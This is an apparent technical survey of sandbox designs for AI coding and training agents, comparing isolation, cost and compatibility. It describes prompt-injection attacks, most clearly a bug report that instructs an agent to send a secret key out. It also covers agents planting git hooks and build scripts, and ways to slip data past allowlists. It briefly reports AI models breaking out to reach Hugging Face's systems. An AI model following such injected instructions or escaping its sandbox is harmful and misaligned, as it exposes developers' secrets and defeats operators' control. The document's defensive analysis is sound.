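Importing libraries can add more time than the isolation boundary does. If each of 200 calls starts Python and spends one second importing pandas, the imports add 200 seconds to the session. This happens even when all the calls share one sandbox, unless the interpreter keeps running between them. The software that delivers commands to the sandbox can also be slow. In Amazon's tests, one open-source system took a median of 203.5 milliseconds to run a trivial command in an existing sandbox, or about 41 seconds over 200 calls.

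Using a fresh sandbox for each call prevents a malicious package installed in one call from interfering with the next. But it also loses the agent's edited files and running servers, so the operator has to copy the files across and restart the servers.

Startup time matters more for the small tool calls of server-side agents. A microVM's 125-millisecond boot takes 25 times as long as a five-millisecond call, so WebAssembly, an operating-system sandbox or a pool of microVMs booted in advance suits these calls better.

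### Ten thousand training runs

During training, thousands of sandboxes are idle most of the time. Yan and colleagues found that Amazon's sandboxes spent 74 to 91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model. Many idle sandboxes can share a processor, but each still takes up memory.

*BunshinRL* gives the example of 256 runs that need 4 GB each, or 1 TB in total. At that size, 10,000 runs would need 40 TB. Amazon reserves 8 GiB per sandbox by default, or about 86 TB for 10,000. But in a sample of 198 of its sandboxes, average memory use was 1.9% of the amount reserved. *Overcommitting*, which means reserving more memory for sandboxes than the machine has, can therefore save a lot of memory, but the machine may run out if many sandboxes need it at once.

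*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training service with about 160 machines, each with some 1.6 TB of memory. A machine has run as many as 3,200 containers or 800 Firecracker microVMs. On one sampled day, the peaks on one machine were 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs.

| 10,000 sandboxes at DeepSeek's densities | Containers | MicroVMs |
|---|---|---|
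| Highest density reported | 4 machines | 13 machines |
| Peaks on the sampled day | 10 machines | 20 machines |

So microVMs needed two to three times as many machines. The two groups did different work, so the boundary may not explain the whole difference.

Firecracker's own process adds only about 3 MB per microVM, or 30 GB for 10,000 of them, compared with 131 MB each and 1.3 TB in total for QEMU. Huang and colleagues found two larger sources of waste. The host and each guest may keep separate copies of the same file data in their page caches, and a guest doesn't automatically return memory it has stopped using. Letting guests read files directly from the host's copy reduced peak memory use by 40% in their tests. Finding unused pages and returning them to the host lowered average use by 21% but hardly changed the peak.

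In a test that started 10,000 sandboxes at once, Amazon's system made half of them usable within 116 seconds and all of them within 308. CubeSandbox, the microVM system, delivered 7,740, but it ran under nested virtualization, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have set it up poorly. Google reports starting 100,000 sandboxes in 17.3 seconds (Kim and Moritz, 2026, *gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE*), but these were spread over thousands of machines, so the rate was at most about three per machine per second. AWS reported up to 150 microVMs per second on a single host in 2020. *GKE Agent Sandbox Cuts RL Cold-Starts to Seconds* (Cross, 2026) cites another Google benchmark, in which the wait for the first command fell from 45–85 seconds to 1–9 seconds.

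Tests on this scale are easy to get wrong. *What 100,000 concurrent sandboxes has taught us so far* (Snelling, 2026) describes a test comparing providers. The first version sent every request from one computer, so it measured that computer's limits. It also deleted each sandbox soon after creating it, so it showed how fast a provider could create sandboxes but not how many it could keep running at once. Snelling's team then spread the work over about 1,000 machines and kept every sandbox running until the total reached its peak.

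When many sandboxes start at once, downloading their images can cause more delay than the isolation boundary does. The programs in DeepSeek's containers read only 4 to 13% of the data in their images. When 8,192 containers fetched data as needed, their tasks finished in about 35 minutes, compared with more than 60 minutes when they downloaded full images.

Some training teams choose containers because they are easier to run in large numbers. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes moving Android environments from virtual machines to containers to remove a limit on scaling, in a system that runs up to 10,000 sandboxes in parallel. But for coding agents, the saving from containers may be small compared with the cost of the model. Yan and colleagues estimate that Amazon's sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the graphics processors in the same training runs. If microVMs tripled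 the cost of the sandboxes, it would still be only 5 to 12% of the cost of the processors.

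## Which interpreters, libraries and packages run in each?

A sandbox that starts quickly and confines code well is still useless for a task if it lacks something the agent's program needs. A program's instructions are built for one type of processor, and its system calls for one operating system. Many programs also need to load compiled libraries, start other programs, run several threads or use a device such as a graphics processor (GPU).

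Python packages usually come as *wheels*, archives that an installer unpacks. The wheels for NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays, contain machine code. The installer `pip` chooses one that matches the processor, operating system and Python version. NumPy's Linux wheels work unchanged in most containers and microVMs and under gVisor. WebAssembly runtimes can't load them, because the wheels' machine code is for a different instruction set.

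| | Processor instructions | What answers system calls | Compiled libraries | Child processes and threads | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | the host's | the host's Linux kernel | from the image | yes | those the operator lends |
| Operating-system sandbox | the host's | the host's kernel | the host's own | yes | those the policy allows |
| gVisor | the host's | the Sentry | from the image | yes | some GPUs and Google's AI chips |
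| MicroVM | the host's | a guest kernel | from the disk image | yes | virtual ones, sometimes a real GPU |
| WebAssembly | its own | nothing; the program calls imported functions | only those compiled to WebAssembly | no child processes, few threads | none |

A Mac developer who shares a project folder with a Linux sandbox can run into the same mismatch. Packages installed on the Mac may contain macOS machine code, which Linux can't load. The agent has to reinstall them, preferably in a separate folder so that the developer's copies keep working.

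### Python compiled to WebAssembly

Pyodide is CPython, the standard Python interpreter, compiled to WebAssembly. Its developers build it with Emscripten, a C and C++ compiler that also provides substitutes for some operating-system services. CPython has supported Emscripten at tier 3, its lowest level of official support, since autumn 2024. A talk at EuroPython (2026) listed "safe code execution for AI" among Pyodide's uses.

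Pyodide needs a JavaScript engine, such as a browser's or Node.js's, and reaches the outside through that engine instead of WASI. By default, `Path("clinic.rst").read_text()` reads from a file system that Emscripten keeps in memory, so the host program has to copy the file there first. Pyodide also lets Python and JavaScript call each other freely, so an operator who runs it on a server must confine the JavaScript engine too. Otherwise, the agent's Python could use whatever the JavaScript around it can reach.

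Packages written entirely in Python usually work as they are. A package with C or C++ code needs a new wheel, which its maintainer builds with pyodide-build. According to Pyodide's *FAQ*, this tool runs the package's normal build but redirects each compiler call to Emscripten. Maintainers often have to switch off optional libraries or skip code meant for one operating system, and some packages need larger changes. Rust code is generally easier to port than C or C++.

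Fortran is harder because for a long time there was no practical Fortran compiler for WebAssembly. SciPy, a library of scientific algorithms, contained a lot of Fortran, so Pyodide's developers translated that code into C with a program called f2c before compiling it.

The new wheel's name records what it will run on:

```
luau_wasm-0.1a0-cp314-cp314-pyemscripten_2026_0_wasm32.whl
```

Here `cp314` means CPython 3.14, and `pyemscripten_2026_0` is the platform version. That version determines which Emscripten compiler and linked libraries are used, according to the build guide from Pydantic, which makes a widely used Python library for checking data. A wheel built with a different Emscripten version may not work.

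Until 2026, package authors had no easy way to distribute such wheels. Pyodide's maintainers built and hosted more than 300 packages themselves and reviewed each new one by hand. PyPI, Python's public package index, began accepting the wheels in April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide*, tried this with Luau, a small programming language written in C++, using a coding agent to produce the 276 KB wheel named above. In June, he counted 28 packages on PyPI with such wheels, including Pydantic's compiled core.

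The packages an agent most often needs for data analysis, NumPy, pandas, SciPy, Matplotlib and scikit-learn, already work in Pyodide, as do cryptography and PyYAML. The documentation for marimo, a Python notebook that can run on Pyodide, also lists the data tools DuckDB and Polars. Pyodide probably has every package needed to analyze a spreadsheet, but a project's unusual compiled dependency may need to be ported first.

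### What still fails in Pyodide

| Feature | What happens | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| child processes | `subprocess.run()` raises an error | none inside Pyodide |
| threads | starting one raises an error | imitations that take turns |
| raw sockets | packages that open them fail | `requests` and `httpx` have special versions for web traffic |
| downloaded Linux programs | they can't run | compile the source to WebAssembly, if possible |

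The first restriction affects coding agents most, because a Python script can't call `git`, a compiler or a shell, and many test suites start other programs. panel-live is another tool built on Pyodide, and its *Known Limitations* gives the error message as "emscripten does not support processes".

marimo supplies substitutes for Python's thread and process tools, so some code that expects them will run. They share the one interpreter and don't use additional processor cores, so a calculation split across eight of these "processes" finishes no sooner.

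Pyodide can also run out of memory. Its 32-bit WebAssembly memory can't exceed 4 GiB, and panel-live sets the ceiling at 2 GB. A pandas analysis may need memory several times the size of its input file, so a file well under a gigabyte could be too large.

### JavaScript

JavaScript needs less porting because V8 isolates run its source code directly. In a standalone WebAssembly runtime, the operator can load a JavaScript interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, such as QuickJS, which runs scripts more slowly than V8.

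Neither arrangement is a full Node.js environment. Many packages from npm, JavaScript's main package registry, call Node's functions for files, sockets and child processes, and they fail unless the host program supplies equivalents. Some also include *native addons*, compiled C or C++ code that Node loads into its own process. An isolate can't load those, but it can run a WebAssembly version if one is available.

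### What gVisor leaves out

gVisor runs ordinary Linux programs, but only those whose system calls the Sentry has learned to answer. Its table for x86-64 processors lists 350 calls, of which gVisor implements 274 fully or partly. The other 76 matter less than their number suggests. Some are obsolete, a few were never part of Linux, and many do things that a container shouldn't do anyway, such as loading code into the kernel or restarting the machine.

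gVisor's *Applications* adds that most of the missing calls have alternatives, which language runtimes find automatically. A program that prefers io_uring for reading files, for example, will usually fall back to ordinary calls. The developers also run the test suites of Python, Java, Node.js, PHP and Go before each release. On their list of tested programs, gVisor marks Claude Code, PostgreSQL, MySQL and Redis as compatible, while systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines, has only experimental support.

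The remaining gaps mostly affect tools that work closely with the kernel:

- Profilers that use the processor's performance counters fail, as do tracing tools based on eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel.
- Programs in the sandbox can't use KVM, so an agent can't start a virtual machine there.
- The sandbox can't mount a disk image in a format such as ext4. The operator has to mount it on the host and share the folder.
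- Limits on processor time and memory apply to the whole sandbox but not between programs inside it, so a runaway test can starve the agent's database.
- Programs receive notice of file changes only if the changes happen inside the sandbox. A web server that reloads when a file changes may miss the developer's edits on the host.

Some restrictions come from the service instead of the Sentry. In Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, which offers both gVisor and microVMs for Kubernetes, containers can't open raw sockets by default, so `ping` and `tcpdump` don't work. Customers can allow raw sockets on some clusters.

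### Compatibility with a guest kernel or the host's own

A microVM has a real Linux kernel, but the operator may have left out parts to save space or startup time. A program that needs a missing file system or network feature then fails, as it would under gVisor. The operator can fix this by building a kernel that includes the feature.

Docker Sandboxes can share the project folder with its microVMs. According to Docker's *Architecture*, the folder has the same path in the microVM as on the host, so the developer can find the project files named in error messages and configuration files. Docker warns against sharing network drives or cloud-synced folders this way, because every file access may have to cross the network.

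An operating-system sandbox avoids most of these problems. It is also the only approach here that can run macOS programs without a macOS virtual machine, so an agent that builds iPhone apps with Apple's tools has few other choices. But software already installed on the machine can still fail when the policy blocks something it expects:

- `sudo apt install` fails, so the agent can use the developer's system packages but can't add any.
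- Programs with their own sandbox may not start. Swift's package manager uses Seatbelt, for example, and macOS refuses to apply a second Seatbelt profile inside another. The developer has to turn off Swift's sandbox.
- The bubblewrap command shown earlier creates a minimal `/dev` folder without the GPU's device files, so a CUDA program finds no GPU until the developer adds them.

### Docker inside a sandbox

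Coding agents often need to build and start containers because many projects run their databases and tests in them. Docker's background service has to create namespaces, mount file systems and configure a network, which processes inside a container normally aren't permitted to do.

Giving the sandbox access to the host's Docker socket would avoid the problem, but it defeats the isolation, according to the documentation for airlock, a virtual-machine sandbox. The usual alternative, *Docker-in-Docker*, runs a second Docker service inside the container. That container normally has to be privileged, which removes much of its protection.

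gVisor can run the second service without giving it power over the host. The operator can grant the sandbox every capability, but these capabilities exist only in the Sentry. gVisor still needs special settings. Raw sockets must be on, and Docker 28 and later must also be able to send packets that the sandboxed code composes itself. Docker 29 needs either an older storage method or an in-memory file system for its images, and large images would use up a lot of memory. Docker's usual way of publishing a container's ports doesn't work, so such containers have to share the sandbox's network.

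A microVM needs less adjustment. In Docker Sandboxes, each microVM has its own Docker service, so the agent can build images and start groups of containers with the usual commands. Google Cloud likewise allows privileged containers in its microVMs, where root controls only the guest. Docker's sandboxes don't share images with one another, however, so five agents working on the same project download and store five copies of each image.

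### Graphics processors

CUDA is Nvidia's system for running calculations on its GPUs. Libraries in the program's own process prepare the work and send requests to Nvidia's driver in the kernel, mostly through `ioctl`, a general system call for controlling devices. According to NanoVMs' *GPU-accelerated Computing with Nanos Unikernels*, the driver's published code has more than 2,600 source files, and CUDA programs need about 270 of them.

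An operator shares a GPU with a container by giving the container the GPU's device files and Nvidia's libraries. Apptainer, a container system common in scientific computing, requires a driver on the host and library versions that match the driver, according to its *GPU Support (NVIDIA CUDA & AMD ROCm)*. Several containers can use one GPU, but they all send requests directly to the host's driver, so a flaw in the driver can expose the host's kernel. An operating-system sandbox with access to the GPU has the same weakness.

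gVisor makes an exception for GPUs to its rule of never forwarding a program's system calls. A component called nvproxy copies each `ioctl` request into the Sentry, translates any memory addresses and file numbers it contains, and sends it to the host's driver. Nvidia can change the format of these requests in any release, so nvproxy works only with driver versions its developers have added. It also supports only selected GPUs and requests. gVisor's *GPU Support* names PyTorch, the machine-learning library, among the software that works.

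A seccomp filter blocks every GPU request that nvproxy doesn't support, so code in the sandbox can't reach part of the driver. A flaw in how the driver handles a supported request is as exposed as it would be in a container. gVisor's developers acknowledge this and tell operators to install driver updates promptly. The Sentry still protects the rest of the host's kernel, so giving a sandbox a GPU wouldn't make it more vulnerable to Copy Fail.

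A virtual machine can instead take over the whole GPU from the host, which is called *passthrough*. Nvidia's driver then runs in the guest. GPUs read and write memory without going through the processor's memory maps, so the host needs an *IOMMU*. This hardware restricts which memory a device can reach, as KVM's second map does for the guest's processor. Without it, code in the guest could use the GPU to read the host's memory.

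| Arrangement | Driver that receives the agent's requests | What a flaw in the driver exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with a container | the host's, with few limits on requests | the host's kernel |
| gVisor | the host's, for supported requests only | the host's kernel |
| Passthrough to a virtual machine | the guest's own | the guest's kernel |

Passthrough gives the host's kernel the best protection from the driver, but the host's security still depends on the IOMMU, the host's passthrough code and the GPU. A GPU may also keep data after a job ends, so a shared service must reset it before assigning it to the next customer.

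Support for GPU passthrough varies among microVM products. Cloud Hypervisor supports it, but Google Cloud's microVMs, which use Cloud Hypervisor, don't offer GPUs. Customers who need one have to choose gVisor. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes an experimental feature for x86-64 Linux machines with a GPU that nothing else is using. The user must build a bundle of driver files to match the guest kernel and rebuild it after each Docker Sandboxes upgrade.

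Firecracker's developers were still working on GPU passthrough in mid-2026, and the June release notes for version 1.16.0 don't list it. A proposal by ShadowCurse (2026) requires PCI, which a hardened microVM leaves off. It also rules out snapshots, because Firecracker can't save the state inside a physical device. A GPU sandbox therefore couldn't start from a snapshot, which is Firecracker's fastest way to start.

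WebAssembly cannot access Nvidia's driver. Browsers offer WebGPU, a standard interface for graphics and calculation, but a Pyodide developer pointed out in 2024 that PyTorch or TensorFlow would first have to support it. Existing CUDA code would still need rewriting.

### Five tasks

In the table below, the pandas analysis reads a modest-sized file and draws a chart, and the CUDA job trains a small model on an Nvidia GPU.

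The npm task installs `better-sqlite3`, a database library with a native addon. Its installation script tries to download a compiled copy from GitHub. If that fails, the script compiles the source, which requires Python, a C++ compiler and some of Node's own files. A network policy that allows only the npm registry therefore blocks the download and may also block the compilation.

Agents can test websites with a headless browser, which is an ordinary browser without a window. Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, confines the processes that handle web pages in its own sandbox. On Linux this sandbox normally needs new namespaces, which Docker's default settings block, so many operators turn the sandbox off. A malicious page that exploits the browser can then reach everything else in the container, including the agent's files. Allowing the system calls that create namespaces keeps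 the browser's protection but exposes more of the host's kernel.

| Task | Container | Operating-system sandbox | gVisor | MicroVM | WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pandas analysis | yes | yes, with the host's Python | yes | yes | yes, in Pyodide, if it fits in memory |
| npm install with a compiled module | yes | yes, if the policy allows the downloads and caches | yes, but slower | yes | no, unless the package has a WebAssembly version |
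| Headless browser | yes, with changed settings | often needs its own sandbox turned off | usually | yes | no |
| Docker build | only with privileges that weaken it | only through a Docker service outside it | yes, with special settings | yes, if the guest kernel has the features | no |
| CUDA job | yes | yes, on Linux, if the policy allows the device | yes, on supported GPUs and drivers | only with passthrough | no |

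A "yes" for a container or microVM means the task works if the image includes the necessary tools and the network policy allows any required downloads. No approach supports all five tasks without special setup. MicroVMs come closest for ordinary development, but they are weakest at GPU work, which containers support easily.

### Does an agent need a whole Linux system?

Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) rejects WebAssembly and V8 isolates for coding agents. Its main practical objection is that an agent in an isolate can't install system packages or run arbitrary shell commands. Development work consists largely of these tasks, so Docker concludes that "for a coding agent that needs a real development environment, WASM isn't one".

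The last three rows of the table are reasons to choose Docker, and so is Pyodide's inability to start child processes. Somebody could port one more package, but an existing project may depend on hundreds of packages, a compiler and a shell script that coordinates them. The agent can't replace all of these just to run the project's tests.

Docker's argument doesn't apply to agents that only make small tool calls. Code that converts dates, filters a table or selects Alice's messages from a chat history needs only an interpreter and perhaps a few libraries. A model usually writes such code on the spot, so the operator can tell it which functions are available and it can work within them. If `subprocess` is missing, the model can often do the same job in plain Python. A full Linux system would add a shell, a package manager and many system calls that the task doesn't need but a hostile script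 could use.

An operator can also combine the two, using a microVM for the project and WebAssembly for small calculations. The choice depends on whether the operator can predict what the code will need. This is easy with a fixed set of tools, but a user who can ask for anything will eventually ask for something Pyodide can't run.

Docker sells microVM sandboxes, each of which uses more resources because it runs a virtual machine and a separate Docker service. Docker acknowledges this on its architecture page, although it claims in a post that the sandboxes involve no trade-off.

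## What harm can pass through access the agent is allowed?

A coding agent needs the project's files, a network connection and often a password or token. With these it can delete the files, publish them or misuse the password or token, without exploiting any flaw in a kernel, a VMM or a WebAssembly runtime.

Prasakis describes a south boundary between the sandbox and the host, and a north boundary between the sandbox and every other machine. Harm crosses the south boundary only towards the host. Across the north boundary, the agent can send private data out or attack someone else's computer, and malicious instructions and packages can come in. A separate kernel strengthens only the south boundary.

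Podala Narasimha draws on an observation, popularised by Willison, that serious harm usually requires three things in one session: untrusted input, access to something sensitive, and a way to communicate with the outside or change something there. Removing any one of them limits the damage, but coding work tends to need all three, so most defences restrict them instead.

### Files the developer runs later

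Docker Sandboxes can mount a project folder directly in its microVM, and the agent's edits then appear on the host immediately. The agent can't run programs on the host, but the developer may run the changed files for it. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists files to check, including these:

| File the agent can change | When it may run outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Git hooks in `.git/hooks` | when the developer commits or pushes |
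| `Makefile`, scripts in `package.json` | during a build or installation |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | when the developer opens the project in an editor |
| `.github/workflows` | on the build server, after a push |
| `.claude/settings.json` | when the developer next starts Claude Code |

*Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a study of compromised coding agents, tested eight attacks in which the agent plants files that the developer later runs. Sandboxing the agent's commands stopped none of them, because the developer ran the files outside the sandbox.

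A sandbox can make some of these files read-only. Claude Code's sandbox protects git hooks, its own settings, editor settings and shell startup files in the project. It can't protect the `Makefile` or the source code in the same way, because the developer may have asked the agent to change them.

Docker's clone mode goes further by mounting the repository read-only and giving the agent a private copy to work on inside the microVM. The developer then fetches the agent's commits and chooses which to merge. The agent can't alter the original or plant a git hook there, but it can still read everything in the folder. That includes files git ignores, such as `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and keys. Anthropic suggests copying only the source files the agent needs, though some projects won't run without those passwords and keys.

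Another option is an *overlay filesystem*, which stores the agent's changes in a separate layer that the developer can inspect and then apply or discard. Like clone mode, it relies on the developer to notice a harmful change. Docker recommends treating the agent's edits like a contribution from an untrusted stranger, and warns that `git diff` doesn't show changes to git hooks. Someone reviewing 3,000 changed lines may also miss one altered build script.

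Names can also mislead a reviewer. If `config.txt` is a link to `.env`, a request to read `config.txt` looks harmless but would read `.env`. The system in *Names Are Not Objects* follows the link first and asks the reviewer to approve reading `.env`.

### Ports and helpers on the host

A developer building a website wants to open it in a browser, so the sandbox has to make one of its network ports available on the host. SideKernel does this automatically, so if a program in the microVM starts a server on port 4000, the developer can reach it at port 4000 on the Mac. Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent will offer a service such as a page that imitates a login form. Docker Sandboxes requires a command on the host to open a port. This prevents ports from opening unexpectedly, but doesn't guarantee that the expected server is the one using an open port.

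Other convenience features also cross the sandbox boundary. Docker warns that local MCP servers run on the host, so an agent inside a microVM can ask them to act with the host's permissions. Programs in Docker's sandboxes can also write text to the host's clipboard, and a developer might paste a command without noticing that it has changed. Sandboxes can also share a store of *skills*, which are instructions and scripts for agents. A sandbox that can write to the store can influence agents in the others, even with no network connection between them.

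### What an allowlist can check

Vercel and Deno run agents' code in microVMs that can connect to the whole internet by default. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) argues that Vercel's customers also need to control *egress*, the traffic leaving the sandbox. In its challenge, Vercel therefore counted defeating its firewall as breaking the sandbox.

An *allowlist* is a list of permitted destinations, and connections to any others are blocked. It should be enforced outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't switch it off. Vercel's host redirects every outgoing TCP connection through its firewall, whether or not the program is set up to use it. For an encrypted web connection, the firewall reads the hostname, which the program sends unencrypted at the start. If the hostname is on the list, the firewall passes the connection on without decrypting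 it.

This check can fail when one server hosts many websites. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* acknowledges that a program can name an allowed site when it opens a connection, then request a different one inside the encrypted connection. Many hosting companies reject such requests, but Vercel's firewall doesn't by default.

The firewall also can't identify the purpose of an encrypted connection. Installing a package and uploading stolen data both look like a connection to port 443, so *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, sends all outside traffic through a proxy that examines each request's address, method and contents. For training sandboxes, *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes similar rules that can allow one path on a website and block another.

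OpenAI lets customers limit agents in its cloud service to the web methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally fetch information without changing anything. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still carry data in its address, so the limit makes data theft harder but still possible.

Allowlists for development work are long. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under security restrictions, used an allowlist of 205 domains adapted from the defaults of Claude Code's web version. The preset list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* has about 70, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. An attacker can open a GitHub account to collect data, and an agent that could post to that account could leak a secret even if every other domain were blocked.

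Mistakes in a policy are also easy to miss, because a sandbox that allows too much still works. Before each agent started, *Permission Denied* tested whether its restrictions blocked direct attempts at forbidden actions, whether they could be bypassed, and whether they still allowed permitted actions.

### Names, models and package registries

Before connecting to a website, a program usually looks up its address through DNS, the internet's directory of names. This lookup can leak data even if the program never connects, because the name in the query can contain a message, which whoever runs that domain's name server may receive. Vercel's firewall therefore applies its list of domains to lookups too, but it leaves DNS unrestricted if a customer allows only numerical address ranges. When a customer filters by domain, E2B allows all traffic to Google's public DNS server unless the customer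 chooses other servers or none.

The agent also has to send text to its language model. If the model runs elsewhere, the operator can't block that connection without stopping the agent, and any secret the agent has read may go to the model's provider. The connection may also give the agent access to the provider's other services. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a relay that by default forwards only requests for the model's output. It blocks the provider's file storage, where one test run could leave material for another, and the provider's own web search, whose traffic would bypass the sandbox's proxy.

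An agent can use a package registry to publish data as well as to install software. The security company PromptArmor points out that anyone with a free account can publish on the npm registry, so an injected instruction could make the agent publish private data as a package. Read-only access would prevent that, but the agent may still be able to download something the operator meant to withhold. In some training tasks in *Avalon-M1*, the public registry for Go packages also served later versions of the project the agent was working on, which could contain the solution.

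A registry run inside the company can still be dangerous, because it may have its own internet connection. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reported that the models got out through an internal package service that their sandboxes could reach.

Many agents need a package registry only at the start of a session. Vercel lets an operator allow access to it while trusted code installs the packages, then block it before the agent's code runs. The registry then stays blocked for the rest of the session unless the agent needs another package. However, a malicious package may already have run during installation, while the network was open.

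### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Many tokens work for anyone who has a copy, from any computer. If an agent can read one in a file or an environment variable, a thief can go on using it after the sandbox is gone. A *credential proxy* keeps the real token outside:

1. A program in the sandbox sends its request without the token.
2. The proxy on the host decrypts the request, using a certificate that the sandbox has been set up to trust.
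3. The proxy checks the destination and adds the token.
4. It opens a new encrypted connection and forwards the request.

SideKernel does this for Claude Code's own login. Vercel's customers can do it for other services, with a policy like this:

```json
{
  "allow": {
    "api.example.com": [
      {
        "match": {
          "path": { "exact": "/reports" },
          "method": ["POST"]
        },
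        "transform": [
          { "headers": { "x-api-key": "REAL_KEY" } }
        ]
      },
      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The agent can submit a report, and the firewall adds the key. The last rule rejects every other request to that service. Without that rule, the firewall would still forward those requests but would not add the key.

The agent can't copy the key but can still use it. If the policy lets the agent submit reports, a deceived agent can submit a thousand false ones or put private data in them. The operator should therefore also give the key as few powers as possible.

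Some credentials don't fit this method. For example, Vercel can't add a password to a connection to a Postgres database. For SSH keys, Docker uses a helper on the host that signs login requests, so the private key never enters the microVM. But Docker gives the sandbox access to this helper by default, so any program inside can request a signature. If the network policy allows the connection, the program could then log in to a server that accepts the key.

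The proxy is also an attractive target because it holds the real credentials and handles requests from hostile code. The operators in *Who Grades the Agent?* add firewall rules that stop a compromised proxy from reaching its own host or private network addresses.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a simpler method in Codex's cloud service, which supplies configured secrets while setup scripts install the project's software and removes them before the agent starts. This works for a password used to download private packages, but not for one the agent needs for its work.

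### Deleting the sandbox afterwards

A sandbox that lasts only one task limits how long a malicious program can run. It also keeps one user's files and any planted instructions from reaching the next user, which is why Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session. Deleting the sandbox can't recall data the agent has already sent or undo changes to a mounted folder.

Users often want to keep part of a sandbox. SideKernel starts a new microVM each time, but its `save` command stores installed packages and settings for later microVMs. If one of those packages is malicious, it will be in every microVM that starts from the saved copy. Docker's microVMs keep their contents across restarts until the user deletes them.

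### An injected instruction to send a key

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported on GitHub. The report contains an instruction to run a command that sends a secret key to an outside website, and the model follows the instruction. OpenAI's documentation gives a similar example, in which the command sends the text of the project's latest commit.

In the first arrangement, the whole agent runs in a microVM with the project folder mounted and an open network connection. In the second, Claude Code runs on the developer's computer with the policy shown earlier, which allows connections to GitHub and npm. The developer has turned on `strictAllowlist`, so the proxy blocks connections to other sites without prompting.

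| What the command tries to do | Plain microVM | Operating-system sandbox with the strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| read a key in the project's `.env` file | succeeds | succeeds |
| read an SSH key in the developer's home folder | fails, because the folder isn't mounted | succeeds |
| send the key to the outside website | succeeds | fails |
| reach the host's kernel directly | fails | succeeds |

The microVM isolates the host more strongly than the operating-system sandbox does, but the attacker still gets the project's key because the command needs only a file the developer shared and a connection the operator left open. In the operating-system sandbox, the command can read both keys, but the proxy blocks it from sending either one to the attacker's website.

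The second result depends on the policy's details. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data leave the sandbox, and the agent needed GitHub to read the bug report. An attacker who expected a strict policy could tell the agent to post the key on GitHub instead. The developer also has to restrict Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages, which the sandbox doesn't cover.

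Without `strictAllowlist`, in the default mode, Claude Code would ask about the unfamiliar website, and a developer with approval fatigue might accept.

Either arrangement would be safer if the agent never had the real key. On Linux, Claude Code's placeholders also work for files, so commands would see a copy of `.env` without the real key. Unless the developer specifies which website should receive the real key, the proxy inserts it into requests to every allowed site, including GitHub. The developer also has to describe which part of the file is secret. If that description matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the original file readable.

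## Which boundary suits which kind of agent work?

With any of these boundaries, an operator can filter network traffic and keep credentials outside the sandbox, so the choice depends more on whose data a breakout would expose and how much of an operating system the work needs.

### One developer's laptop

When an agent runs on a developer's laptop, there are usually no other customers to protect. The most likely harm is a mistaken deletion or an injected instruction that makes the agent misuse the developer's files and keys, and neither requires a kernel flaw. By October 2026, Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had a built-in sandbox, according to Cornelißen's *Agenten-Sandbox* (2026). The operating-system sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex suit a developer who is watching the agent, because the agent can use the tools already installed and the developer can step in when a command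 fails.

A microVM makes more sense when the developer isn't watching the agent. Docker Sandboxes runs Claude Code, Gemini, Codex and Kiro in microVMs. Prasakis dates its release to January 2026 and describes it as free but closed-source. Users can add agents that Docker doesn't supply. In *Docker Sandboxes Kits*, Bisi (2026) packaged one called Command Code and had a proxy on the host supply its API key. Bisi describes running agents in these sandboxes in "YOLO mode", where they don't stop to ask for approval. According to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026), Docker also runs such microVMs on its own servers, with the same commands as on a laptop.

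A post on Docker's website argues that shared-kernel containers suited software that its developers had written and reviewed, but don't suit agents' code. The post's author had been checking an agent's results without reading every file it changed, and would have missed an altered git hook. This is a good reason to use some kind of sandbox, but a weak reason to choose a microVM in particular, because an agent in a microVM can still alter the hook if the project folder is mounted directly. Claude Code's sandbox is weaker than a microVM, but it makes the hook read-only.

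### Why many developers use no sandbox

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) currently used a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never tried. The 33 current and former users named these difficulties most often:

| Difficulty | People who named it, of 33 |
|---|---|
| setting up tools, shell and logins from scratch | 8 |
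| ports, `localhost` or other networking | 8 |
| sharing files with the host | 7 |
| managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| the first installation | 5 |
| slowness | 4 |

Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. Six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

The 35 people who had never used a sandbox gave different reasons: 21 had never considered one, 11 knew of no good option, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. An easier microVM might bring back people who gave up, but a sandbox that is on by default would reach more of the people who had never considered one.

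Seven of the 35 also said that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. The survey counted them as never having used a sandbox, so 38.2% probably understates sandbox use among its respondents. If all seven had the built-in sandbox turned on, the figure would be 33 out of 68, or 48.5%.

The survey is a rough guide at best. Prasakis recruited people informally through professional contacts, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech's online groups. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects a lower rate among developers in general. Prasakis also wrote the questions and then built a product to address what respondents reported.

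### Comparing the products

Prasakis turned the three most common difficulties into 23 pass-or-fail tests for microVM sandboxes that run coding agents on a Mac. The tests included opening a port while the sandbox is running, pasting an image into Claude Code and keeping installed packages after a restart.

| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setup (9 tests) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
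| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
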